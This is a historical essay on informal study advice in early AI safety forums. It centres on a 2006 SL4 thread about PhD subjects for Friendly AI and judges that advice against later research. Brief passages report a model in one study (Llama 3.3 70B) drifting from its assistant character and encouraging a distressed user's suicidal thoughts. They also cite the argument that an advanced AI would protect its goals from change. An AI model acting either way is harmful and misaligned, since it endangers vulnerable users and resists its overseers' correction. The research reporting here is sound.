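# Informal Mentorship in Online Communities and the Research Priorities of Early AI Safety

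## The mailing lists, forums and people, and how advice can be judged

AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, people who wanted to work on it had no degree course to apply for and hardly any employers, so they asked on mailing lists, blogs and forums what to study. Those who answered were often amateurs too. They recommended mathematics, neuroscience, programming or machine learning, and disagreed about whether to get a doctorate. Some readers spent years following their advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who started his own mailing list at nineteen, appears throughout these exchanges.

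### Friendly AI, and where a newcomer could read about it

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the goal Friendly AI. He applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and asked that their actions benefit humans and not harm them. This described outward behaviour and left open what would have to go on inside the machine to produce it. He thought a seed AI, his term for a first program able to improve its own design repeatedly, might quickly go far past the human level. Its designers could not count on it staying unintelligent or believing false things, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. On this reasoning, safety had to depend on the AI's goals.

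Yudkowsky took an example from the sceptics. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the story only works because every listener recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. Humans can already make that judgement, and he hoped an AI could come to understand it fully.

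In 2001, the mailing lists were the closest thing to a classroom for a student of AI safety. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, lists only one small institute and some books and papers for the early 2000s. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a first symposium on machine ethics both date from 2005. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A professor of computer science could easily have never heard the phrase. Yudkowsky's document had a long list of answers to common questions, which he had drawn from years of mailing-list discussion.

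### From Extropians to LessWrong

The oldest of them was the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute ran in the 1990s for people who hoped that technology would extend human lives and abilities. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over some eight years, on topics including cryonics, Mars and politics. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer engineer Wei Dai were all members. The list was a good place to follow arguments between clever people, but it offered little practical guidance on what to do next.

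That, at any rate, was among the complaints that Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave as grounds for a new list. The Singularitarians wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, "as fast as possible". Their charter offered a common forum for requesting advice, but hardly to everyone. Yudkowsky approved each subscriber himself. He asked strangers for an intended first post or a reason to admit them, excluded philosophy and ethics as topics, and sent beginners back to Extropians. He also remarked that the movement had more brains than money, so he would relax his standards for a millionaire. (The charter dates the launch to Sunday, March 11th, and Timelines repeats this. But the announcement went out on 5 April and promised a launch on 11 April, which really was a Sunday, so March looks like a slip.)

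SL4 followed, and its first email was sent on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. People needed no credentials to answer posts there. That March, a subscriber forwarded a newspaper report in which Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies might cause human extinction. Greg A (2000) replied in *Re: washington post article* with what amounts to a pitch for his own company's automation technology.

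On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organisation behind much of the later advice. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to MIRI, the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that getting its values right would be a problem. (Researchers now call that problem alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with what the systems aim at.) The two accounts are compatible, since one can put "Friendly" in a mission statement well before grasping how hard it is to achieve. But the change matters for anyone reading the old advice, because a newcomer who wrote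 to Yudkowsky in 1999 was asking someone who wanted to build smarter-than-human AI quickly, and by 2003 he thought it dangerous by default.

Live chat began in February 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited anyone who wanted to meet the regulars, and added that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". The chat room turned out to be more welcoming to beginners than the list. SL4's page for it, from about 2004, described it as "sometimes newbie-friendly", with a dozen or more people present at any hour. The page also cautioned that a helpful stranger might be someone who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish" rather than an experienced member.

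In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He wrote blog posts first. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main author, and by April 2009 Yudkowsky had completed the Sequences, a long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI. They became the seed material for LessWrong, a forum open to other writers, which he launched in early 2009 (February according to Timelines, early March according to the EA Forum). In its review of that year, the institute, then abbreviated SIAI, called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". By 2011 LessWrong had roughly a thousand times SL4's activity, and one subscriber was proposing to shut SL4 down. Part of the reason was that commenting on a blog is less trouble than joining a mailing list.

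### Learning from the regulars

Gordon Worley was there for nearly all of this and describes it from a pupil's perspective in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. He guesses that he came to Extropians from the technology news site Slashdot, probably because he was interested in nanobots or cryonics. He moved on to SL4, where Yudkowsky's arguments eventually convinced him that AI would be dangerous by default, and then to the chat channel, which he remembers as fun and "a huge time suck".

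Nobody set a syllabus, but when Yudkowsky became absorbed in cognitive biases and Bayes' theorem, the others studied them too, along with quantum physics and evolutionary psychology. Worley, an engineer by education, came round to Bayes only after studying information theory and thermodynamics. He also recalls the group concluding that "we were all too stupid to help", even though they were convinced of the danger. He says that after he kept failing at a simple piece of Bayesian reasoning in one exchange, Yudkowsky wrote a full guide to the subject out of frustration.

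Bayes' theorem is a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The guide, which Yudkowsky published in 2003 and which survives in an archived copy as *Bayes' Theorem*, opens with breast screening. Take 10,000 women aged forty who go for a routine mammogram. Of these, 100 have cancer, and the test comes back positive for 80 of them. It also comes back positive for about 950 of the 9,900 who are healthy. So 1,030 women get a positive result and only 80 of them have cancer, which is 7.8%. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

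P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive) = 0.80 × 0.01 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

According to the guide, most doctors put the figure between 70% and 80%. They start from the fact that the test detects 80% of sick women and forget how few women are sick.

Worley's story is one man's memory some twenty years later, and he warns that parts of his timeline are fuzzy. He places the institute after the chat channel, although the institute was a year and a half older. The guide doesn't mention any particular pupil, but its introduction is consistent with his story. In it, Yudkowsky mentions his own attempts to introduce people to Bayesian reasoning, and says that people find it very hard to learn from a tutor and forget it soon after the tutoring ends.

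So a lesson that failed with one person became a text anyone could read, and the same thing happened on a much larger scale with the Sequences. The guide reached many readers, but Yudkowsky misjudged who they would be. He later admitted that he had written it for elementary-school children, while his fan mail came from undergraduates, journalists and professors. He had also assumed that a reader who understood one such calculation would pick up the rest of the Bayesian outlook unaided. If he could misjudge his readers that much when explaining a calculation, it seems fair to wonder how well he could judge what they should do with the next five years.

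Work took Worley away from the lists. He joined a startup, moved to Berkeley, lived in a group house with another SL4 veteran, and eventually wrote about AI safety. He calls his approach "definitely not in the mainstream of research" and says he has mostly run through his ideas on the subject. He thinks he has had some influence on others. It is hard to say whether the lists gave him a vocation or just good company, since he already liked nanobots.

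### Informal mentorship

Informal mentorship here means guidance on what to learn or work on, given in posts, comments or private messages, with no formal duty on either side. Unlike a doctoral supervisor, who has to read the thesis, someone who gave advice on SL4 might never find out whether the questioner took it or whether it worked.

Much of the advice took the form of public replies. In July 2001 a list member asked whether ten or twenty part-time volunteers could do useful coding under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that the institute might open up the development of tools. Others can correct a public reply, but people in quite different circumstances may also read it years later as if it were meant for them.

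Reading lists were more deliberate. *Creating Friendly AI* had one in its appendix, with sections for nonfiction, websites, fiction and video. People also invited members of one venue to another. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai told members of the discussion group he ran that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong, and that they were likely to find the ideas around the Singularity fascinating too. Some guidance went by private email, and Anna Salamon asked would-be fellows of the institute to start that way in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*.

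Dai explained his invitation by saying he had noticed "a very strong correlation" between interest in his group's topics and interest in the Singularity. He invited people because they were already likely to have both interests. If many of them had later gone into AI safety, LessWrong might have received credit for a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joined rather than by what anyone told them afterwards.

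### Three tests for a recommendation

It is easy to go back to a forum post from 2005 and mark it right or wrong by what happened since. That runs together at least three questions, and they can have different answers:

- Did the recommendation fit its author's plan? If the adviser was right about how AI would arrive and what would make it safe, was this a sensible thing to learn?
- Did the skill prove useful later, given how AI and AI safety research had actually turned out by late 2026?
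- Whom did it turn away or delay?

Suppose that in 2002 a forum regular expects half a dozen programmers to build the first general AI out of hand-written logical rules. A student asks what to study, and he tells her to spend two years writing rule-based systems. The advice suits his plan, but it turns out to be of little later use, because the leading systems of 2026 learn from data instead of having their knowledge written in by hand. A second reader, halfway through a statistics degree, sees the same post, concludes that the field has no use for him, and goes into insurance. The adviser never hears about him. Losing him may well be the post's greatest harm, and it would have been a harm even if the rules had worked.

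The question about the plan is meant to protect advisers from hindsight, but it can protect them too much. A bad plan can make strange advice look coherent, so one also has to ask whether the plan was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Later usefulness is also hard to interpret, because a skill can prove useful for reasons its advocate never had in mind. A student who learned probability theory to design a seed AI, and ended up using it to evaluate language models, got something valuable from a mistaken forecast. That counts in favour of the advice, but it is much weaker evidence of the adviser's foresight.

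### What the archives leave out

The question of who was turned away is the hardest to answer because it has the least evidence. Private email, which may have held the frankest advice, never entered the public archives. The Singularitarian charter told members to treat any post not marked public as semi-confidential. The public record is also incomplete. A reader of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* pointed out that the list's newer archive begins about a year and a half after the older one stops, and most of the links in the old messages are dead. Worley, one of the few people who have tried to document the community's history, called it "not very well documented" in a later talk, *A Short History of Postrationality*.

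People who left these communities seldom write about their time there. Someone who asked a question on SL4 at nineteen, got a brusque answer and went into unrelated work has no reason to publish an account of it, and may not want a stranger to dig the exchange up. It seems right to follow by name only those who have described their own path in public, although this limits the sample to people who stayed or at least stayed interested.

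The screening example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose a survey found that 80 of 100 working safety researchers had read LessWrong when they were young. This figure would correspond to the test's 80% success rate among the sick. To learn how often reading LessWrong led to a career in safety, we would also need to know how many people read it and did something else, and nobody kept that count. Even that count wouldn't show how many of the 80 were already heading for a career in safety before they read LessWrong.

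## A 2006 mailing-list thread on what to study for a PhD

On 3 December 2006 Anthony Mak, who was about to start a PhD, asked the SL4 mailing list which disciplines would be useful for Friendly AI and what direction his research could take. He hoped that part of his doctorate, though not all of it, would help, and he apologised in case the question was off-topic. On 5 December three members sent him long answers within eighty minutes of one another. Together they recommended more than two dozen subjects, and they disagreed about many of them.

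### The replies

Philip Goetz (2006), in *Re: What are useful for a phd?*, wrote the earliest of the three. He had a PhD in computer science and AI himself, and he told Mak that becoming a computer science major was "probably the worst thing you can do". Mathematics was good, provided Mak skipped set theory and abstract algebra and took plenty of statistics and probability. Much of a computer science degree (compilers, operating systems, computer architecture, a dozen programming languages) had no bearing on AI, in his opinion. He then sorted other subjects by their use for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of a human mind:

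- Not very useful: game-tree search, which explores moves and countermoves as a chess program does; unification, a procedure for making two logical formulas match; natural-language processing, the handling of human language by computer; commonsense reasoning and "naive physics", attempts to write down what everybody knows about everyday objects; and the philosophy of AI.
- Possibly useful but overemphasised: symbolic logic as a way to store knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists.
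- More useful: agent architectures, which are designs for how a program's perception, memory and action fit together; psychology and neuroscience; probability theory and Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other; neural networks; optimisation, the search for whatever settings score best on some measure; and genetic algorithms, which search by mutating and recombining candidate solutions. Goetz also put signal processing here, along with several statistical techniques for data analysis and the study of systems that change over time, such as chaos theory and artificial life.

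Mak had asked about Friendly AI, but Goetz's headings were about AI and AGI. The two were easy to conflate on SL4, where many members expected that whoever built the first such AI would also have to make it safe. However, a subject can be very useful for inspecting an AI even if it is little help in building one, so some of the thread's assessments look better or worse depending on which the student wanted to do.

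Hector Zenil, another subscriber, objected to one of Goetz's terms. Goetz had dismissed "complexity theory", by which he meant distinctions between problems that a computer can and can't solve at all. Zenil pointed out that the name for this is computability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* draws the same line: a problem is computable if a computing device can solve it in principle, and complexity classes then group the computable problems by how much computation they need as they get bigger. (Zenil seems to have been well placed to correct him. Zenil, in *Dr Hector Zenil FRSM*, lists affiliations with Oxford, Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, and a book on algorithmic complexity, which concerns the shortest program that can produce a given output. The name and the subject match, so this is presumably the same man. If so, he already had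 the interest when he posted.)

Yudkowsky confirmed the distinction and mentioned a third field with a similar name, the "complexity studies" of the Santa Fe Institute. He had never heard of anything relevant to AI from it. He thought it suited physics but not organisms or minds, which optimisation processes have shaped.

For anyone "genuinely interested in the F part of FAI", Yudkowsky added five subjects to the lists: evolutionary biology with its mathematics; evolutionary psychology, which explains human motives and habits of thought as adaptations to ancestral life; heuristics and biases, the study of mental shortcuts and the errors they cause; decision theory "as taught by analytic philosophers", the study of what makes a choice rational; and at least one course on functional neuroanatomy, or which parts of the brain do what, together with the disorders that follow brain damage. He gave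 no reasons for any of them, but said the right choice would mostly depend on what Mak wanted to do. He told Mak not to expect to get a PhD and then invent the whole field of Friendly AI, but offered to tailor the recommendations if Mak had a specific issue in mind. He was the only person in the exchange to ask about Mak's goals, as a supervisor would have.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher with a PhD in mathematics, replied to Goetz's message line by line. He called the remark about computer science "a major overstatement", since a student could get a strong grounding in AGI alongside the degree, as long as he didn't expect the degree to provide it. For his own PhD, Goertzel had avoided set theory and abstract algebra, as Goetz recommended, and studied advanced analysis (roughly, the rigorous theory behind calculus) instead, but nearly all of it turned out to be irrelevant to AGI. He thought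 no single discipline would teach Mak what he needed, and that choosing between computer science, mathematics, psychology and neuroscience mattered much less than a habit of gathering knowledge from all of them.

Goertzel agreed with Goetz about agent architectures, psychology, neuroscience, probability and neural networks, and strongly agreed about dynamical systems and chaos. He considered signal processing and the data-analysis techniques worthwhile but "not terribly relevant to AGI", and expert systems totally irrelevant. He partly defended game-tree search and language processing, and defended logic more warmly.

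Goertzel's fondness for logic also led him to defend descriptive complexity, the part of complexity theory that measures how hard a problem is by the kind of logic needed to state it. He thought everyone should understand its founding result, Fagin's theorem. According to the theorem, the problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class called NP) are exactly those that one can state in existential second-order logic. The theorem concerns worst cases, whereas an AI designer would care more about typical ones. Goertzel bet "my uncle's left elbow" that someone would eventually extend the theory to average cases and that AGI theory would benefit, and the bet appears to be still open.

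Mak doesn't seem to have published any account of what he studied or did next, so it is impossible to say whether any of the advice helped. It must have been hard to use, because a doctoral student has time for perhaps half a dozen courses and nobody ranked the subjects by importance. Goertzel did at least post his objection to Goetz's verdict on computer science the same afternoon.

### How the subjects turned out

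Goetz was most wrong about natural-language processing. A student who took his advice in 2006 would have skipped the subject that led to the leading AI systems of 2026. Those systems are language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text.

Goertzel had replied that statistical language processing had taught researchers a lot about the nature of language, and that this was relevant to AGI because it bore on human intelligence. He deserves a good deal of credit for this, though he valued the field as evidence about people and wasn't forecasting language models. He added that the algorithms of the day were "not the way a mind would process language". His later reading list, *AGI Curriculum*, must date from 2017 or after because it recommends Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He still describes the statistical approach there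 as un-AGI-like, but he goes further than in his reply by expecting any AGI that learns language to rely on similar statistical phenomena "to a certain extent".

Goetz also has a point. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes language-processing researchers on what happened to their field when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy said that ChatGPT had eliminated "entire types of research, not just specific projects". So a student who had started on language processing in 2007 might have seen much of the specialised work become obsolete. Even so, I'd guess, as most people in AI probably would, that this student was better prepared for what followed than one who had avoided working on language.

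Tree search has also done better than either man expected. Goetz listed it as useless, and Goertzel defended it only as an illustration of forward chaining (reasoning from known facts to a conclusion) and backward chaining (reasoning from a desired conclusion to the facts that would establish it). Tree search is now a standard way to find mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the basic method. A trained model proposes possible next steps, and the program tries them and backtracks when one fails. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, added a network that estimates how promising a partial proof is, an idea from AlphaZero, the company's chess and Go program. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

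The technique carries over because proofs branch much as games do. A winning plan in chess must work against every reply, and a proof step may split a goal into several parts that all need proving. *Aristotle* (2025) presents a prover that uses one model to suggest steps and score positions, and its search alone can prove many university-level and olympiad problems. *Reap* (2026), from November, runs the search inside Lean. These provers mostly work backwards from the goal, so Goertzel was right about why to study tree search but underrated how directly it would apply.

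Lean is based on symbolic logic, which Goetz thought universities overemphasised. He was right that nobody would get to general AI by writing down knowledge as formulas, but logic has turned out to be very good at checking a neural network's output. Lean is also a programming language, and building a search into it requires some of the knowledge of languages and compilers that Goetz told Mak to do without.

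On principal component analysis (PCA), one of the data-analysis techniques, Goetz was right and Goertzel wrong, at least for a student of safety. PCA finds the few directions along which a mass of data varies most. Given n lists of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, with their average subtracted, the first component is the direction w of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) × [(w · x₁)² + … + (w · xₙ)²]

and each later component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this to three language models. The work belongs to interpretability, research on what the internal parts of a trained neural network represent and do. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the network's internal activity over the answers in which the model played the role convincingly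 enough, and ran PCA on the averages.

Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character lay close to the consultants' end, so the researchers could monitor a model's position relative to that end. For this they used a simpler calculation, the assistant's average minus the average of the other roles, because PCA's first direction might mean something else in another model. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range along the axis mitigated this. This research doesn't help anyone build an AGI, so Goertzel could fairly say that he had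 answered a different question.

Yudkowsky's recommendation of decision theory has aged well too, and he was right to specify the philosophers' version. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learning agents, includes Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability p, then on average

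- taking the opaque box alone brings $1,000,000 × p
- taking both brings $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p)

and the single box does better once p is above 0.5005. Yet the boxes are already full or empty, and taking both always adds $1,000 to whatever is there. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about and takes both.

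This looked remote from engineering in 2006, but copies of the same AI model now interact in practice, and each copy's choice is evidence about the other's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason causally, treating its opponent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Philosophers' decision theory clearly helps to describe such behaviour, but it is harder to say whether it has made any AI safer.

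The same experiment shows why Goetz wanted statistics. Kundu and colleagues sampled each decision ten times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a similarity score of 80% but in none at higher scores. The standard error of a 70% rate from ten samples is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the fall to zero is well outside sampling noise, while a fall to 60% would have meant little. A student of heuristics and biases would also recognize a framing effect, since some models cooperated significantly less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Two of them even responded to scores that were random noise.

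Evolutionary psychology is the hardest of Yudkowsky's five subjects to assess. He argued elsewhere, roughly, that natural selection built human kindness and spite, so an AI would have neither unless somebody put them in. Language models complicate this argument because they pick up human-like characters from human writing without anyone designing them. Lu and colleagues checked a version of Google's Gemma model from before its assistant training and found that roles varied along nearly the same main directions, which suggests that these directions came from the text. Researchers can study such characters without knowing why humans evolved to have them. Evolution is still useful to safety researchers as an analogy for training, because it selected people for having offspring, yet people often want other things.

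| Subject | Views in December 2006 | Later work that bears on them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language processing | Goetz against; Goertzel partly for | Text prediction is the first stage of training for the models that Lu and colleagues studied |
| Game-tree search | Goetz against; Goertzel for, as an illustration | *Aristotle* finds olympiad-level proofs by tree search |
| Symbolic logic | Goetz thought it overemphasised; Goertzel for | Lean checks every step of the proofs in *Aristotle* |
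| Programming languages and compilers | Goetz against | *Reap* runs its search inside Lean |
| Neural networks | Goetz and Goertzel for | Lu and colleagues map characters inside three of them |
| Optimisation | Goetz and Goertzel for | Reward-based training improves the provers in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* |
| Statistics and probability | Goetz for; Goertzel for probability | Kundu and colleagues report standard errors for models' choices |
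| Principal component analysis | Goetz for; Goertzel against | Lu and colleagues use it to find the main direction among roles |
| Agent architectures | Goetz and Goertzel for | Kundu and colleagues test how similar agents treat each other |
| Decision theory | Yudkowsky for | Six of nine models in Kundu and colleagues cooperate with close copies |
| Heuristics and biases | Yudkowsky for | Kundu and colleagues find framing effects in some models |
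| Evolutionary psychology | Yudkowsky for | Human-like roles probably come from text, according to Lu and colleagues |

The recommendations come out of this better than the dismissals. That is partly because recommending is safer: an adviser who names twenty subjects will be right about several, and nobody holds the others against him. Dynamical systems and chaos theory, for instance, had strong support from both Goetz and Goertzel and have stayed fairly marginal in AI. A dismissal can do more harm, since a student who believes it never finds out what he missed. (All three men recommended some neuroscience, which SL4 had been discussing for years.)

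### Pei Wang's curriculum

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, gave the same kind of advice from just outside the Friendly AI circle. He and Goertzel edited a book together, and SL4 carried *ANNOUNCEMENT*, an invitation to the AGI-08 conference that welcomed psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers as well as engineers. Wang also taught AGI formally. Wang (2012), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the syllabus of a course at Peking University, with lectures on logic, uncertainty, memory and self-control in machines.

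Wang's *Suggested Education for Future AGI Researchers* sets out the equivalent of roughly 25 one-semester courses: ten undergraduate courses and ten graduate courses, each with a textbook, and twenty advanced topics of about a month each. A student could follow this plan, unlike the advice in the emails to Mak. Wang also warned that the crucial decisions included what to leave out, so adding topics was "not always a good idea". He called the plan highly personal, and every one of the twenty advanced topics includes something he wrote.

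Wang's plan requires operating systems and the theory of computation, both of which Goetz had told Mak to ignore. It follows the thread's advice on probability, psychology and neuroscience, and includes decision theory, as Yudkowsky had recommended. But decision theory is only one course among many in the plan, while *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a later list on LessWrong, places it right after the introductory reading. Wang's plan has no course on evolutionary psychology and no topic devoted to AI safety. Machine learning gets one graduate course and one month of advanced reading. That month includes a survey of deep learning and the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with the tree search that Goetz had dismissed.

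Wang left out Friendly AI because he thought the approach was mistaken. He explained why in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Wang saw intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He argued that an adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, so its designers can't determine its behaviour by choosing its first goals carefully. Safety would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design", just as parents can't ensure at birth that their children will never commit a crime. He thought research on building AGI had to come before research on making it safe, because nobody could work out how to educate a machine without understanding how it worked.

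Muehlhauser answered that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He also said that much of the safety work, such as finding out what humans want, didn't need a working AGI. One reader turned Wang's comparison with children against him, arguing that if making an AI safe is like raising a child, then building one is a bad idea, because people are terrible at educating children. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people and not Genghis Khan.

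Later models partly support Wang's view. Their developers instil the assistant's character by further training a model that has already learned from human text, rather than writing the character into the program. This is closer to education than to designing a goal system. Lu and colleagues conclude that such training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character, as Wang might have expected, and they needed finished models to discover this. But Muehlhauser was right that some of the work could start early, since the decision theory that Kundu and colleagues use to interpret their results is decades older than the models. Wang's curriculum would have prepared a student rather poorly for either kind of research. It has seven full courses on the mind and brain, from memory to child development, but none on linear algebra, the mathematics behind both neural networks and PCA.

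## Advice about neuroscience and the brain

Few reading lists in AI safety have given the brain as much room as Wang's did. The early community's record on neuroscience is mixed, though a common complaint is that it dismissed the subject. In 2001 Yudkowsky criticized AI researchers for knowing too little about the brain. Ten years later he argued that progress in some kinds of brain research could be dangerous, which is different from thinking the subject useless.

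### Yudkowsky and the connectionists

On 22 January 2001, in a mailing-list thread about AI on television, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be happy if a few AI researchers learned some functional neuroanatomy, some evolutionary psychology, and some cognitive science from after the 1950s. Anders Sandberg asked, with a smiley, whether he meant people "like us connectionists". Connectionism is the older name for building AI from artificial neural networks that learn from data, and Sandberg was using such networks to model memory.

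Yudkowsky praised the handful of connectionists who tried to build biologically realistic networks and read neurology for ideas, saying they "do cool work". In his view, the other connectionists pictured the brain as a uniform lump that could reason about anything, boasted that their programs worked like the human brain, and read concepts into single units of networks that "an earthworm would sneeze at".

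He objected to most neural-network research because it contained too little neuroscience. A student who took him seriously would have bought a neuroanatomy textbook, and he recommended much the same to Mak in 2006. But the student would also have learned to look down on neural networks with little basis in biology, and the leading systems of 2026 descend from those networks.

### Brain science in a design for AI

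Yudkowsky also followed his own advice in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for a book that Goertzel co-edited. He set out a design for a general AI in five layers: code, sensory modalities (systems like sight and hearing), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He opened with the brain's hundred trillion connections and the 52 distinct areas on each side of its cortex, the folded outer sheet. He took these as evidence that intelligence comes from many specialised parts working together. He called the search for one principle behind intelligence "physics envy" and blamed it for most of AI's failures.

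Some of the argument came from genetics. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each part depends on its own gene, and each gene is present in 20% of the population. The chance that somebody is born with all five is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

so an eye like that would be nearly useless to the species. Complex organs can evolve only if almost everybody has the genes for them. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should ignore what makes one person a little cleverer than another, and study the machinery that all humans share and an amoeba lacks.

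His use of the brain itself was more tentative. Patients who lose the ability to recognize faces often lose other kinds of fine visual expertise too, which suggested to him that the same circuitry has a more general function. A designer who left it out of an early AI as a human peculiarity might therefore miss something important. He thought early AI researchers had made this mistake when they assumed that reasoning didn't need the senses, since human thought seems to reuse the circuits for seeing and hearing. Still, he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", because natural selection can't plan ahead as a human designer can.

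The advice to learn neuroscience fits this plan well. Anyone who expects to design a mind part by part needs a list of the parts, and there was no better source for one than the brain. The plan itself has aged badly. Yudkowsky grouped neural networks with search trees as simple tools that one could train on any problem easy enough for the available computing power, and he meant this as a limitation. Computing power then grew enormously, and neural networks learned many of the parts by themselves.

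### Whole brain emulation and its by-products

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain in enough detail to run it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a long technical report on how to do it in 2008. The idea appealed to people who worried about AI, because a faithful copy of a decent person would presumably still be a decent person. Yudkowsky accepted that faithful copies of specific people would give humanity better odds than whatever AI happened to come first. But by the early 2010s he was arguing against speeding up the research, roughly as follows:

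1. An emulation needs a detailed scan of a brain, a model of how its cells behave, and a computer fast enough to run the result.
2. Parts of this knowledge become useful long before all of it is ready. Engineers built aeroplanes before they could build a machine that flapped its wings like a bird, and AI designers could likewise borrow a few principles from the brain without copying one.
3. Somebody might also run a poor copy. It could resemble a generic human, a patient with brain damage, or nothing that was ever sane.
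4. Neither the borrowed principles nor the poor copy would preserve a particular person's known character, which was the whole attraction of emulation.
5. Faster progress would also leave less time for safety research to grow.

On this view, it would be good to get a working brain emulation without the research behind it, but bad for a foundation to fund that research.

Some LessWrong members were unconvinced. One of them suggested pushing only the scanning technology, so that good scans would already exist when computers became able to simulate neurons, and nobody would be tempted to make do with bad ones. A defender of the argument replied that better scanners would help every project, careful or careless, and that a team which insisted on a faithful copy would be slower than its rivals. The critic then asked why the institute supported work on decision theory, which might also help people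 build dangerous AI, without doing a similar analysis first. Suppose that such work makes a friendly AI ten times as likely and an unfriendly one 1.1 times as likely. If their chances were p and q to begin with, the work adds 9p to the good outcome and 0.1q to the bad one, so it does net harm whenever

p < q/90

With p at 0.5% and q at 50%, for example, the good outcome gains 4.5 percentage points and the bad one gains 5. The defender answered that an AI with a faulty decision theory might work well enough to be dangerous, while an AI that people could trust with great power would need a correct one, so this research helped careful people far more than careless ones. That seems reasonable, but nobody had measured it. The institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had spent some person-months, but not yet person-years, on the question of emulation.

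Someone who believes all this must think that AI designers could learn useful things from the brain, since otherwise there would be no reason to fear that they would. But their advice to a newcomer could be much the same as that of someone who thinks neuroscience is useless, since neither would recommend joining a neuroscience laboratory. The argument is also much stronger against a large funding programme than against a single career, because one more doctoral student hardly changes how fast neuroscience moves, and reading a textbook doesn't change it at all.

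### Dissent on LessWrong

Chris Hallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, complained that the forum was strong on psychology, which treats the mind as a black box, but rarely discussed neuroscience. He had a philosophy degree and had majored in neuroscience for part of his time as an undergraduate. Most of his post was textbook material on how particular brain regions, and the wiring inside them, do particular jobs. He was provoked by a live debate in June 2011, in which Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson that the brain was "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista. Yudkowsky argued that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and that the cortex has only 52 areas on each side. He inferred that something so simple and yet so powerful must embody perhaps a thousand deep insights into intelligence.

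(He had used the same 52 areas in 2002 to show how complicated intelligence was. The two positions are just about compatible, as a thousand insights is still a lot more than one.)

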